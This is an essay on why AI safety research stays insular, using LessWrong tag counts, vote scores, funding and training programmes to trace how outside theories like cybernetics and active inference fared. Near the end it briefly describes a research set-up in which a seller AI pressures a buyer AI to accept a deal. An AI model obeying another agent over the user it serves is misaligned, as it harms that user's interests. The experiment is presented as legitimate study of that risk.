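Personal ties help the field move quickly but also keep it closed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair describes choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, which has worked on the internal model principle. He says a stranger who applies has to be vetted, so "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Dovetail is more open than most groups to ideas from control theory, yet Altair has the same reason as everyone else to prefer people he knows. The article also cites a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor,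 that lists the reasons researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. One is that they already work with everybody they want to talk to.

The same habit can lead people to repeat old work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, ignore the mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Alignment researchers did something similar with Wiener's point about supervision.

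Funding comes from a similarly small group. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is Transformer's main funder and also funds Resolution. An advocate of an unfamiliar theory therefore needs to persuade only a few people, but has few other funders to approach if they refuse.

### What people post and what readers reward

Volunteers tag posts on LessWrong, so the number of posts with each theory's tag is a rough measure of interest in it. These totals are from LessWrong's list of tags on 22 August 2026.

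| Tag | Posts |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1,493 |
| Decision theory | 590 |
| Agent foundations | 345 |
| Reinforcement learning | 249 |
| Embedded agency | 150 |
| Predictive processing | 78 |
| Free energy principle | 72 |
| Singular learning theory | 66 |
| Good regulator theorems | 35 |
| Perceptual control theory | 10 |
| Cybernetics | No tag |
| Enactivism | No tag |

For each post on the free energy principle, there are about 21 on interpretability and 8 on decision theory. The gap is wider for perceptual control theory on the Alignment Forum, whose page on the topic lists only one post, a research agenda about human values.

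The count measures how much people write, which isn't the same as uptake. Singular learning theory has had more uptake than the free energy principle but has fewer posts, and much of the work on it appears in papers and code. A theory can also have many posts because people keep arguing about whether it means anything.

People can still discuss a subject under another tag when it lacks its own. LessWrong's *Systems Thinking* tag, for example, includes a post about the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer and his "pond brain", and another arguing that AI systems should keep several quantities in balance, which is a cybernetic idea.

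LessWrong's *Free Energy Principle* tag lists 52 posts, the latest from July 2025, but at least three are not about Friston's principle. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario about superintelligence. Another is about the free energy formula in singular learning theory, and a third proposes a way to make chemical elements out of helium.

Much of this writing also depended on one person. Roman Leventov, who defended Friston's theory against Byrnes, wrote 13 of the 52 posts, all between July 2022 and January 2024. He wrote 12 of the 27 posts from 2022 and 2023, which make up more than half the list. He was also the last person to edit the tag's description. The total had reached 72 by August 2026, so people kept writing about the subject after his burst of posts, although volunteers may also have added the tag to older ones.

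Readers' votes on LessWrong are the closest thing to direct evidence about incentives. Byrnes's case against the free energy principle scored 155 points. Leventov's reply, published the next day, scored 27, and the median for his 13 posts was 20. Byrnes had the better argument on most points, and readers are supposed to vote for better arguments, so these scores don't prove that LessWrong rewards people for agreeing with its existing views.

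Kulveit's own post fits poorly with his explanation. It presented active inference favourably and scored 96, the highest of any post on the list that argued for the theory's relevance to AI. It was an eight-minute read and applied the theory to language models, which were widely discussed that spring. In October 2022, a post by the alignment researcher Andrew Critch that used Markov blankets to define the boundaries of agents scored 90. A year later, a post by Abram Demski of MIRI arguing that agents' boundaries are not Markov blankets scored 82. LessWrong's readers were willing to upvote posts for and against these ideas when the author connected them to a problem the readers already had.

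### Why readers have to choose

The best reply to the complaint about absorbing knowledge was written long before the complaint, in the 2009 argument over perceptual control theory. djcb, the reader who had disliked the sales pitch, wrote that new theories of great potential value arrive every day and that most of them are wrong. Since nobody has time to pursue them all, "we have to be selective". Somebody asked djcb to name another theory with as much potential value to him personally. That missed the point, because potential value is much easier to claim than to check.

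A rough calculation shows why it makes sense to ask for a result before learning a theory. Suppose one theory in twenty is useful, and each takes three months to learn properly. Learning all twenty would take five years. Now suppose that a day spent on a worked example is enough to reject nine in ten of the useless theories, and that the useful one always passes. Working through twenty examples takes twenty days and leaves about three theories to learn, for a total of roughly ten months.

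This saves effort only if there is a worked example to read. If a theory must have one to be worth studying, jamii was right to give up on Friston's papers. But that rule would also reject a useful theory whose supporters hadn't yet had the time or money to produce an example. Singular learning theory might have failed the test early on, since its first grant came before its main results. Alignment researchers didn't apply the rule to MIRI's theory of agents either.

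People who expect advanced AI soon are more selective about what they study. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and three months is about the fastest that a conference can publish a paper. Someone with that view is unlikely to spend a year studying Ashby's work on cybernetics. This explains less about the years before 2020, when many people in the field thought advanced AI was decades away and Ashby's books had long been available.

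### Programmes for bringing ideas in

People usually enter the field through its existing researchers. MATS, the largest training programme, matches newcomers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications have grown about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Mentoring teaches newcomers to do the kind of work their mentors do, so a student of cybernetics has little opening unless a mentor wants one.

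A few smaller organisations looked for people and ideas from outside the field. Conjecture, a London AI company, started Refine in 2022 to help newcomers develop research directions unlike the existing ones. Refine has 34 tagged posts, about a tenth of MATS's total, and did not become a lasting programme. It seems to have produced no work on any of the four traditions. This may be weak evidence about the traditions themselves, because they were already old and Refine was looking for new ideas.

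PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looked more promising for theories like these. Nora Ammann and two colleagues founded it, and its fellowship brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment for a few months. In a 2024 interview with AXRP, Kulveit said its scope was broad enough to include the law. One fellow, Gabriel Weil, worked on how people might sue AI companies over the risks they create. Adam Shai was an affiliate when he and his colleagues found belief states inside a transformer. PIBBSS therefore helped bring an outside theory into the field, but that theory was computational mechanics, not one of the four traditions.

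Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, launched the company Softmax with two co-founders in 2025. It works on what it calls "organic alignment", by analogy with the way cells come to act together as one body. An enactivist would recognise the interest in living things that form larger wholes. But Softmax pursues this biological aim with ordinary machine learning, training many simple agents with reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Unlike a cell, which depends on its body to stay alive, a simulated agent needs its group only as far as the designer's reward makes it so.

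Of the four traditions, only active inference gained an institutional home this way. Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague after leaving Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2024 he named four collaborators, including Ammann and Tomáš Gavenčiak. The group gives most of its members a regular job, unlike a fellowship. It also ran events and an online chat group for people interested in both active inference and alignment.

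Its most ambitious project was a theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees. Kulveit told AXRP that existing mathematics describes how members influence a group better than how the group influences its members. Social choice theory can combine employees' preferences into a company decision, but it can't easily express what it would mean for the company to want more loyal employees. In markets, influence runs in both directions because traders affect prices and prices affect what traders do. But traders can only buy and sell, whereas people in a company also advise, persuade and sabotage one another. Kulveit hoped that mathematics based on active inference could describe these interactions. He called the project "a bit of a moonshot" and didn't claim to have succeeded.

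The group spent the rest of its time in 2024 on agents with limited reasoning power, which it modelled loosely on active inference, and on experiments in which language models negotiate. In one set-up, an AI system buys a car for its user from another company's AI system. The buyer has to help its user without obeying the seller, which may tell it that the deal is too good to miss. This problem is useful to study, but studying it doesn't require Friston's mathematics.

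The group's members produced much of the work that connects active inference to alignment, including Kulveit's writing on simulators and Da Costa and colleagues' plan for aligned agents, which Gavenčiak co-wrote. But in a later comment on the EA Forum, Kulveit said the group was still small and worked mainly on the psychology of language models and the gradual loss of human influence to AI. People can work on either subject without using active inference.
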